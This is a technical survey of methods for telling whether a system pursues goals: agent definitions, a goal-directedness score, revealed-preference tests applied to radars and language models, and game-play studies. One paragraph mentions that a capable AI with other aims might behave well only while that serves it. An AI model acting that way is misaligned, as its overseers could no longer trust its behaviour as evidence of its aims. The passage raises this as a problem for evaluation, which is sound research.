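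Kenton and his co-authors prove that a systematic set of such experiments identifies every decision and the goal it serves, but only under strong assumptions. Each agent must choose a best response after every change, stick to one option when several are equally good, and affect its own goal through its decisions. The experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between the variables. Real counterparts will often break the first condition. For instance, a slow learner would look like a fixed rule in a short experiment.

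The definition also excludes some systems that Orseau and colleagues would count as agents. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it isn't an agent by itself, although the thermostat and its designers together are one. A program that learned by trial and error and no longer changes is usually not an agent, but its training process is. AlphaGo's network can be described briefly as something that wants to win, but it would fail this test if the rules of Go changed and nobody retrained it.

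### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

The goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. So for every average payoff that is attainable, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

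π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the system observes, d is its decision, U is its utility and β is its competence. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of a policy π that chooses among n options is then

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

Suppose a mouse can smell which side the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has β = log 2, at which the model also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

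Scores measure evidence and add up over decisions. A typical record from the first mouse is about seven times as probable under the 80% model as under coin-tossing after ten choices, and over 200 million times as probable after a hundred.

For a task with many steps and a known utility function, an algorithm calculates the value of each move by working backwards from the end. It then raises β if the real policy achieves more utility than the model and lowers β if it achieves less, until the two match. This finds the right answer because there is only one peak. If the utility function is unknown, a neural network assigns a utility to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together to best predict the behaviour. This search can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound on the score. The utility must not depend on the system's own actions. Otherwise, every policy that never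 randomizes would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both methods in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. A policy that made a wrong move 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the true goal, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. With the goal unknown, they scored 26.1 and 2.9. The first policy was fairly good, but it probably scored only 2.4 for the true goal because it was as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. Under the model, a competent system would be especially likely to avoid serious mistakes.

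In a second experiment, the policies were optimal but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | Score, true goal | Score, goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying, so the score for the true goal mostly fell, though it rose slightly at the last step. The score with the goal unknown stayed high because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal. An observer looking for the best-fitting goal would therefore have inferred a narrower goal than the real one. With one goal square, the search for an unknown goal scored lower than the true goal, which suggests that the search missed the best-fitting goal.

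To use the method, the observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment and see what they achieve, so a record of actions is not enough. The method also measures behaviour only in the situations that arise, so two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's could help separate real goals from ones that merely fit behaviour under the usual conditions.

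### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether someone who knew everything a person would do, in every situation, could work out what that person wants. They split the person into a reward function R, which ranks outcomes, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π = p(R). They show that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The coffee seller could explain her rival's prices in at least four ways:

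- It wants profit and pursues it well.
- It wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that.
- It wants only to set the prices that it does set.
- It wants nothing and follows a rule.

All four explanations predict the same prices, including after any probe.

Picking the simplest explanation does not solve the observer's problem. The second explanation is almost as short as the first because it only adds two minus signs, and reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The third and fourth need little more than the policy itself, which any explanation has to contain in some form. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human wants would be longer because it must also specify people's biases, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this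 claim with examples but do not prove it.

They solve this by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. The tests above all contain some. Orseau and colleagues allow only four goals, and MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals about the system's own actions, which removes the third explanation. Neither removes the second, because in both methods a system that reliably avoids something can score as well as one that reliably seeks it. The coffee seller can fill this gap by assuming that shops seek profit, which is safe enough for a shop but less so for an unfamiliar machine. If she only wants to know whether her rival adapts to incentives, she doesn't need to choose between the profit-seeker and the inept loss-seeker, because both adapt in the same way.

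McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for every system that never randomizes, some combination of goal and believed environment makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which any other action permanently ruins the system's chances of success. Being optimal for some goal therefore cannot distinguish agents from other systems, which they describe as a challenge for the Bayesian test. (Tests of utility maximization avoid this problem by fixing in advance what the choices cost.) One reply is that a goal that lists every correct action takes as long to write down as the corresponding device, so the Bayesian test gives it no advantage, but this relies on a prior that favours short descriptions. McGregor and colleagues agree that some attributions are more useful than others, but say that their framework cannot yet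 identify them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason they give is that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. An experimenter can rule out some of these by, say, swapping in a different cheese, but there is always a finer distinction left to test. Another reason is that some situations reveal nothing about goals. If the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, random and optimal behaviour are the same. This second point barely weakens the case for MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

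Their objection about interaction matters more for repeated play. They imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. Each must predict what the other will do because its best move depends on the other's strategy, but MEG treats the rest of the world as a fixed environment. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer who is also a player can partly avoid this problem by following a fixed rule for a while. The counterpart then faces a fixed environment and the single-agent methods apply, provided it doesn't suspect that the rule will change.

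Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They recommend watching systems in realistic simulations, but accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. Their view is close to that of Orseau and colleagues, who had called their own definition relative. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices such as where to draw the boundary between it and its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. The answer is still not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the priors will calculate the same probability, and they can check the most probable description against actions they have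 not yet seen.

An observer can predict a capable system's behaviour well and still be wrong about its aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well when that is useful to it. One response is to examine the system's internals as well. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), for example, defines an agent by whether its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about its surroundings. An observer who sees only actions can't do this, and would instead have to create a situation in which the possible aims lead to different behaviour.

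## Testing whether a radar maximizes a utility function

A drone pilot who cannot inspect an enemy radar can still vary how she flies and record how the radar responds. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) examines when such a record shows that the radar is optimizing. Engineers call a radar cognitive if it adapts its pulses and divides its time among targets to make the best use of limited resources. A simpler radar might sweep the sky on a fixed schedule.

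Krishnamurthy and his co-authors model the radar as a consumer so that they can apply an economist's revealed-preference test to its choices. In one version of the problem, the observer flies several drones over a series of periods. The radar buys beam time on each drone, which a receiver on the drone can measure. A drone's price is the precision with which the radar can already predict its movements. A drone that swerves a lot is hard to predict and so has a low price. The observer therefore sets the prices by choosing the manoeuvres, which serve as probes.

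In period t, p_t is the list of prices, x_t is the list of amounts of time the radar buys, and p_t·x_t is the total cost, the sum of each price times its quantity. The radar maximizes utility if there is a fixed function U, rising with every quantity, such that in every period x_t gives the highest value of U among the purchases the radar can afford. The observer doesn't know U and doesn't assume a particular form for it.

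### Afriat's theorem

There are infinitely many possible utility functions, but the observer does not have to try them one by one. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite record, these three statements are equivalent:

- Some utility function that rises with every quantity makes each purchase the best one affordable at the time.
- There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each per period, such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of periods s and t.
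- The record satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

In the inequalities, u_t is the utility of the purchase in period t, and λ_t is the value of an extra unit of budget in that period. The utility of purchase s can exceed that of purchase t by at most the value of the extra budget s would have required in period t. If s would have required less budget than t in that period, its utility must be lower.

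GARP expresses the same requirement without utilities. Purchase A is revealed preferred to purchase B if B would have cost no more than A when the radar chose A, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. If A is revealed preferred to B, GARP requires that A cost at least as much as B when the radar chose B.

Suppose there are two drones, and two radars each have a budget of 4 in both periods:

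| Radar | Period | Prices | Purchase | Its cost | Cost of the radar's other purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the expensive drone | 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| | 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tracks the cheap drone | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 4 | 4 | 8 |
| | 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 | 4 | 8 |

The radar that tracks the expensive drone violates GARP. In period 1, it could have bought its period-2 choice for half the budget, so it must prefer what it bought in period 1. Its choice in period 2 implies the opposite preference. Afriat's inequalities become u_2 − u_1 ≤ −2λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ −2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

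The radar that tracks whichever drone uses less of its budget per unit of time passes, because its choice in each round would have exceeded its budget in the other. The inequalities are now u_2 − u_1 ≤ 4λ_1 and u_1 − u_2 ≤ 4λ_2, which hold when u_1 = u_2 = 0 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1. Afriat's proof shows how to construct a utility function from any such solution. Here it gives min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 4, where a and b are the units of time spent on each drone. Maximizing the simpler function a + b would lead to the same choices, so we can't tell from the record which of the two the radar maximizes, if it maximizes either.

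*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives two ways to run the check on longer records. The observer can use a linear-programming solver to look for numbers that satisfy all the inequalities. With N periods, there are about N² inequalities and 2N unknowns. She can also check GARP directly with Warshall's algorithm, which joins direct comparisons into chains to find every pair of purchases they connect. This takes on the order of N³ steps, or about 125,000 for 50 periods, which is trivial for a computer.

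If the radar passes, the observer can predict its response to new prices, because the new purchase must also fit GARP. But the prediction may be very loose. Suppose both prices are 1 and the budget is again 4. For the radar that tracked the cheap drone, every way of dividing four units of time between the drones would fit its record, so the two periods of data don't narrow the prediction at all.

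### Allowing for noisy measurements

The observer measures the radar's response with some error, and even a small error can make a radar that maximizes a utility function appear not to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore turn the check into a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the radar maximizes a utility function.

1. The observer finds the smallest slack Φ that makes the inequalities solvable for the measured purchases y_t. With slack, they read u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t [p_t·(y_s − y_t) + Φ].
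2. She simulates measurement errors ε_t many times. In each simulation she records M, the largest value of p_t·(ε_t − ε_s) over all pairs of periods, which is the most that the errors could have distorted any one comparison.
3. She rejects the null hypothesis if M exceeds Φ in no more than a chosen share γ of the simulations, such as 5%.

The radar that tracks the expensive drone needs a slack of 2. Suppose the four measurements have independent, normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.3, M exceeds 2 about 3.5% of the time, so the observer rejects the null hypothesis. If the standard deviation is 0.5, M exceeds 2 about 21% of the time, so the observer does not reject it from the same record.

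The test rejects a real maximizer with probability at most γ. A maximizer's true purchases satisfy the inequalities exactly, so a slack of M is always enough to absorb the errors, and Φ cannot be larger than M. The observer therefore rejects a maximizer only if M is in the top γ fraction of its distribution. Φ can also be no larger than M when the radar is not a maximizer, because an error can hide a real contradiction. The theorem's converse claim, that any such radar is a maximizer, is therefore false in general, but the bound does not depend on it.

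The theorem bounds Type-I errors, which here means rejecting a radar that is a maximizer. The abstract of the 2020 paper describes it as a bound on Type-II errors, which means accepting a radar that is not a maximizer, but Krishnamurthy's 2025 version confirms that the bound is on Type-I errors. The bound ensures that an observer looking for optimizers will miss few of them, but it doesn't limit her false positive rate. That rate may be high, because M is the worst distortion among all the comparisons, and there are 380 comparisons with only 20 periods.

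In simulations without noise, the test worked well. Over 50 periods with two prices, radars that maximized three different utility functions all passed, while radars that responded at random failed with high probability. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then simulated a radar dividing its time among three drones over 20 periods, with randomly chosen prices and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The results for maximizing and random radars were almost identical, and practically every random radar passed.

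Better probes reduced this error. An algorithm chose them by adjusting 60 prices, one for each of three drones in each of 20 periods. In each round, it nudged every price up or down at random and estimated from 100 simulated trials what share of random radars would pass the test. It did the same for the opposite nudges, then moved the prices in whichever direction let fewer pass. After 200 rounds, the share of random radars that passed had fallen from 100% to about 20%. The test still had at most a 5% chance of rejecting a real maximizer.

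This improvement is specific to the radars in the simulation. The random radar spent random shares of its budget on the three drones, much like Becker's random households. An observer in the field would not know how a non-optimizing radar behaves, and prices that expose random spending may not expose other non-optimizing behavior. The 20% also excludes random radars whose true responses happened to satisfy GARP.

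All these radars were simulated. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2018) applies revealed-preference tests to real records of human behaviour, including an auction among Princeton undergraduates and electricity use in Ontario.

### How often random choice passes

Even without noise, a random chooser may pass the test by luck. In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed estimating how often this happens by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets. The share that violates GARP is the test's power against random choice, and the share that passes is its false positive rate.

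In the example with two drones, a radar that picks a random point on each budget line violates GARP only if it spends more than two-thirds of its budget on the expensive drone in both periods. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so random radars pass 89% of the time. If an observer starts with even odds between a maximizer and a random radar, a pass should raise her probability of a maximizer to only 53%. If random radars passed 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to 95%.

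Watching more drones over the same number of periods makes the test easier to pass by chance. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, with a fixed number of periods, the share of random choosers who violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods (here, drones) grows, as long as relative prices keep varying. In their example with two budgets, random choosers pass 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% with three.

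This is because random spending on many goods tends to spread out evenly. Suppose the observer flies many drones, and half the prices double between two periods while the rest are halved. If the radar spreads its spending evenly, either period's purchase would cost (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25 times as much at the other period's prices. The radar therefore couldn't have afforded either purchase when it made the other, so no contradiction can arise. It can contradict itself only if it concentrates its spending in each period on the drones that are cheaper in the other, which is unlikely by chance. With prices of 2 and 1 that swap between periods, radars that spend at random pass 89% of the time with two drones, 93% with four and 98% with ten.

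Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with prices that varied about as much as those in American grocery records. With ten periods and at least nine goods, random choosers passed the test more than 90% of the time. Doubling the periods raised this threshold only to 13 goods. Price changes that are too large also weaken the test, because budget lines that rarely cross allow few comparisons. With 25 periods, halving the spread of log prices raised the threshold from 14 goods to 42.

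The choice of probes therefore matters even without noise. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods and 20 periods, random choosers passed 97% of the time when each new budget made the previous purchase exactly affordable, but only 77% when prices were drawn independently. Some experimenters use the first design, which seems a good way to create useful comparisons, but one extreme price could move the next budget line so far that it hardly crossed the others.

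An observer can recover some of the test's power by assuming more about the utility function. For example, she might assume that the radar's ranking of ways to divide time within one group of drones doesn't depend on how it treats other groups. With 24 goods and ten periods, random choosers passed 99.96% of the time without this assumption, at most 73% of the time with three groups of eight, and at most 7% with six groups of four. But a radar that fails this stricter test may still be maximizing a utility function that violates the added assumption.

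### Fixed rules that pass and optimizers that fail

A test with high power against random choice can still miss a fixed rule, because many fixed rules satisfy GARP at any prices. A radar that always tracks the lowest-priced drone makes the same choices as a maximizer of total beam time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated such a maximizer, and it passed. A radar that always spends half its budget on each of two drones makes the same choices as a maximizer of the product of the two beam times. A radar that never changes its response also passes, because choices can violate GARP only if they differ.

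Passing the test proves that some stable utility function would explain the purchases, but not that the radar computes or pursues one, or that it would change its behaviour if incentives other than prices changed. The observer has varied only the prices. She could also vary what tracking a drone is worth, for instance by sending the cheapest drone away from anything the radar might be protecting. A radar that tracks the cheapest drone by rule will keep following it, while one that is trying to protect something should turn to the others. To interpret the result, she needs some idea of what the radar's goal might be.

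An optimizer may also fail the test, which assumes that prices affect which allocations of beam time fit the radar's budget but not how the radar ranks them. In the example, the radar that violates GARP always tracks the drone with the higher price, which is the one whose movements it can predict best. Its aim may be to keep a firm lock on one drone, so it picks the easier one. That aim would be stable, but no fixed utility function of beam time could describe it. A learner may fail too, if it abandons early choices that turned out badly.

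The test also assumes a budget, on the argument that the radar can devote only enough resources to reach a certain overall precision. If the radar's real limit is its power supply or its total time, the observer will draw the budget line in the wrong place and may misjudge which options were within the budget. A radar that detects the test may also alter its responses.

### Measuring near misses

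One mistake is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure how far a record is from satisfying it. The most common measure, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), is the largest factor, up to 1, that can multiply every budget when comparing purchases without leaving a contradiction. The radar that tracks the expensive drone spent 4 when its other purchase would have cost 2. Its contradiction disappears only once the budgets are halved, so its CCEI is 0.5.

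Krishnamurthy lists three alternatives to the CCEI. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another, which is again 0.5 here because dropping either purchase is enough. Varian's index allows a different factor for each purchase and takes the highest possible average. Only one of the two budgets has to shrink, so the index is 0.75. The minimal cost index adds up the cost differences in the comparisons the observer would have to ignore and divides by total spending. Here the observer has to ignore one comparison, with a difference of 2 out of 8, so the index is 0.25. Lower is better on this index. The CCEI is quick to compute, but the other three can take impractically long for large records.

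Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the CCEI can equal 1 even when a record violates GARP. This can happen if one purchase would have cost exactly as much as another, because shrinking the budget even slightly removes that comparison. Andrews proves that the problem almost never arises if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and every choice uses up its budget and depends only on the current prices and income. A high CCEI can still mislead if random choosers would score nearly as well on the same budgets.

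### Several radars at once

Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph extends the test to radars that may be working together. The radars coordinate if they divide a joint budget to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. The observer sees the network's total power use but may see only part of each radar's contribution. She therefore uses a solver to search for a division of the total that fits her partial measurements and lets every radar pass the individual test. Because any such division is enough, the radars pass more easily than they would if she had observed each one fully.

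Another extension tests whether several players' actions fit a Nash equilibrium of a concave potential game. In a potential game, one function rises whenever any player gains by changing only their own action. When this function is concave, it is highest at the equilibrium, so the observer can use inequalities much like Afriat's. The restriction to such games is important because, as Krishnamurthy notes, any record may satisfy the revealed-preference conditions for games in general, in which case no behaviour could count as evidence against equilibrium play.

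### Rationality tests of language models

Language models are easy to test this way because researchers can give them as many budget problems as they like. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged a CCEI above 0.997 in each area tested: risk, time, social preferences and food. People in comparable experiments scored lower.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with newer models. In the risk task, a model divided 100 points between two accounts, knowing that only one of them, picked at random, would pay out. A point was worth more in one account than in the other, and these values changed in each of 25 rounds. In the social task, the model divided the points between itself and somebody else. Each model went through each task 100 times, with these average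 CCEIs:

| Model | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |

Average scores in earlier experiments with people ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. Wang and colleagues also simulated random choosers, who scored significantly lower than all four models. With two goods and 25 budgets, the test can rule out random choice but not a fixed rule, since a model that put 50 points in each account every time would score a perfect 1.

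The two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once and when they had to choose from a list of options. Telling a model to act as a person of a certain age, gender or occupation made no significant difference to any of the four. However, Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models violate GARP considerably more often. An observer who does not know a model's instructions therefore cannot assume that its score will carry over to another setting.

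*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) takes random choice as its null hypothesis, the reverse of the radar test. A model passes only if it is more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. In each of 161 rounds, Seror gave 39 models the same five moral questions, including whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each round offered 100 sets of answers, and the answer to one question limited the answers to the others. Seven models passed, compared with about two expected by chance. The test did not show that the other 32 were more consistent than random choosers, though some may have been.

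None of the 39 models satisfied GARP exactly. Seror had expected some violations, because the 100 options might not include the answer that a consistent model would have picked. All the models would have failed a test whose null hypothesis was that they were maximizers, as in the radar test without noise.

A model may also make consistent trade-offs and still be swayed by things that should not matter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a clear difference between the two in tests where models chose between risky investments. It used the scores a model gives each option before picking one. Someone who sees only the choices would have to ask the same question many times to estimate these scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that test results vary with the prompt, model, model version and subject, and recommends against treating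 them as evidence of a stable utility function.

Andrews suggests that the tests may be more revealing in richer settings than the usual two goods, since data from language models are easy to collect. Crawford and Tian's results show that the extra data would be essential, because a random chooser passes the test more easily when goods are added without many more choices.

Andrews also proposes training models to be more consistent by penalizing them for a low CCEI. The penalty would not determine what a model aims for, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible aims. A model could also be consistent without having aims of its own. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP. According to Andrews, this made the model much better at predicting what consumers would choose. A model that predicted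 consistent shoppers well enough would pass the test itself by reproducing their choices.

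## Modelling opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's moves. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, whatever has happened before. Someone who plays this perfectly leaves the same kind of record as someone rolling a die, so the record shows no signs of calculation.

A player who picks moves by rolling a die and one who is optimizing get different results when their opponent is predictable. Against someone who plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, the die roller still wins a third of the rounds. A player who notices the pattern can play paper every time and win half. An observer may therefore learn much more from how a counterpart plays against a weaker opponent than from a match between two experts.

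### Random play in professional tennis

Tennis players also need to be unpredictable, because a serve is easier to return if the receiver knows where it is going. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each first serve as a small game in which the server aims left or right while the receiver guesses a side. In their illustration, the server wins the point with these probabilities:

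| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

At equilibrium, the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, so the server wins 65% of points on either side. Spectators can't see the receiver's guesses, but they can check whether the server wins equally often on both sides.

Walker and Wooders compared how often servers won points when serving to the left and to the right in ten tennis matches between top men. They divided the 3,026 first serves into 40 groups by match, server and side of the court. Overall, servers won 64% of points when they served to the left and 65% when they served to the right. The two rates differed significantly in one of the 40 groups, and chance alone would produce about two such groups. A joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.85, meaning that equilibrium play would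 produce differences at least this large 85% of the time.

The joint test has moderate power. If receivers guessed each side half the time, servers in the illustration would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right, and the test would detect this difference 58% of the time. If receivers guessed left 40% of the time, the test would detect the resulting difference 98% of the time.

Equal win rates are evidence about the receivers more than the servers. When a receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points with any mixture of serves, even one that follows a fixed rule. To test the servers, Walker and Wooders counted runs, or unbroken series of serves to the same side (left, left, right, left has three runs). At the 1984 French Open, John McEnroe served 42 times to the left and 30 times to the right from one side of the court. Those serves would average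 36 runs in random order, but his had 45, so he switched sides too often. Across all 40 groups of serves, the excess of runs was too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001).

Amateurs in a laboratory did worse on both tests. Walker and Wooders reanalysed an experiment by Barry O'Neill in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times. Win rates differed significantly between cards for 10 of the 50 players, and 15 failed the runs test on the order of their choices. Two or three players would fail each test by chance.

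Later work on tennis supports the result for win rates but questions how much it proves. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) used a much larger data set and a more powerful test, and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely and women's somewhat less well. Higher-ranked players also fit it better. In *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, Tang, Hsu and Huang collected matches that passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests, yet simple rules that use little information explained many top players' serves better than equilibrium play did. Researchers also disagree about whether serves depend on earlier ones. According to *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches* (Spiliopoulos, 2018), a 2007 comment by Hsu, Huang and Tang found no such dependence.

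Tennis offers better evidence of optimization than rock-paper-scissors because its equilibrium proportions are unequal. A receiver who guesses by tossing a coin will get those proportions wrong, so guessing one side the equilibrium two-thirds of the time suggests that something has adjusted the guesses to their payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium proportions are equal, so a player can match them by rolling a die, without any adjustment.

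An observer cannot assume that capable AI agents will play the equilibrium in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents that learn their opponents' strategies and respond well to them eventually come close to equilibrium play in many repeated games. The proof excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where every equilibrium requires randomizing.

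### Playing against predictable bots

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. In the table, a step forward means going from rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock.

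| Bots | How they choose a move |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Step forward, or step back, from their own last move |
| 3 and 4 | Beat the player's last move, or copy it |
| 5 and 6 | Repeat, step forward or step back, depending on whether they won, lost or tied |
| 7 | The same, but also depending on their own previous step |
| 8 to 15 | Count patterns in the player's moves, predict the next move and beat it |

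The first seven bots follow fixed rules 90% of the time. The other eight learn a model of the player. The simplest counts how often the player repeats a move, steps forward or steps back. The most complex tracks how these steps depend on the result of the last round and the player's previous step.

Each bot works as a test because a player who chooses at random wins, on average, a third of the rounds against it. Beating one bot proves little, since a player who always steps forward beats the bot that copies without having noticed anything about it. But bots 1 and 2 require different replies to the same last round, so no rule that looks back only one round can keep beating both. A counterpart that keeps beating both must also be using earlier rounds.

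The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues tested the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B. Each model played every bot 20 times and made 90,000 choices.

Both people and models won far more than a third of their rounds against the simpler fixed-rule bots. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people were winning at a similar rate. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against bot 7. The three stronger models could beat the next two hardest fixed-rule bots, but people and GPT OSS 120B did no better than chance against them. GPT OSS 120B got worse as games went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history.

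The learning bots were harder for both people and models. Against the two most difficult, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of their rounds. Choosing moves uniformly at random would win a third on average against any opponent, so the bots must have found patterns in their moves. The three stronger models won only slightly more than a third.

The comparison between language models and people was not quite even. Before every choice, the models received a complete list of past rounds and were asked to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round but had to remember the earlier ones, although the experimenters told them that the bots' strategies were fixed. Part of the models' lead may therefore reflect better records rather than better reasoning.

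### Searching for a program that predicts the player

Win rates show that a player has found a pattern but not how. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for short programs that predict each player's next move from the game so far. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores:

1. The search starts from a program that gives every move a probability of 1/3.
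2. A language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads some earlier programs with their scores and proposes a change to one of them.
3. Each program has up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. An optimization routine sets them to fit the recorded games.
4. The program receives one score for how well it predicts games that it was not fitted to, and another for simplicity, which depends on how many operations and variables it contains.
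5. The system uses the results to propose further changes.

The researchers ran the search on half of the games and kept the other half for the final evaluation. They then picked the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best one.

The prediction score is the typical probability that a program gave to the move the player made. Random play scores 0.333, and the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. Ten typical moves are therefore about 48 times as probable under this program as under random play, so an observer choosing between only these two explanations would soon reject random play.

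Wang and colleagues also compared AlphaEvolve's best programs with two stronger baselines. One was a model from behavioural economics that learns the value of each move after each possible pair of recent rounds and also forecasts the opponent's moves. The other was a recurrent neural network, which can capture complicated patterns but is hard to interpret. AlphaEvolve's programs predicted every player better than the behavioural economics model did. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B as well as the neural network did, and predicted the other three models better.

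All of the chosen programs combine two ways of learning. The first is a table of how well each move has paid, which in most of the programs depends on what both sides played in the previous round. The second is an opponent model, which forecasts the opponent's next move and favours the reply that beats it. The opponent models differ in size:

| Player | What the program's opponent model tracks | Numbers stored |
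|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows each other move | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves | 27 |

Suppose a bot repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order. In the smallest opponent model, each move occurs a third of the time, so the model can't predict the next one. The nine-number model records that paper follows rock, so a player using it favours scissors after a rock. A player with the smallest model can still learn to beat this bot by trial and error, because the table of past payoffs will eventually show that scissors does well after rock. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger opponent models explain why the stronger language models won more.

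Unlike the program for people, the programs for the language models also learn from moves the player did not choose, by calculating what those moves would have earned. When the researchers used one player's program to predict another player, the programs for the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable, but the human program predicted every language model less well than that model's own program did.

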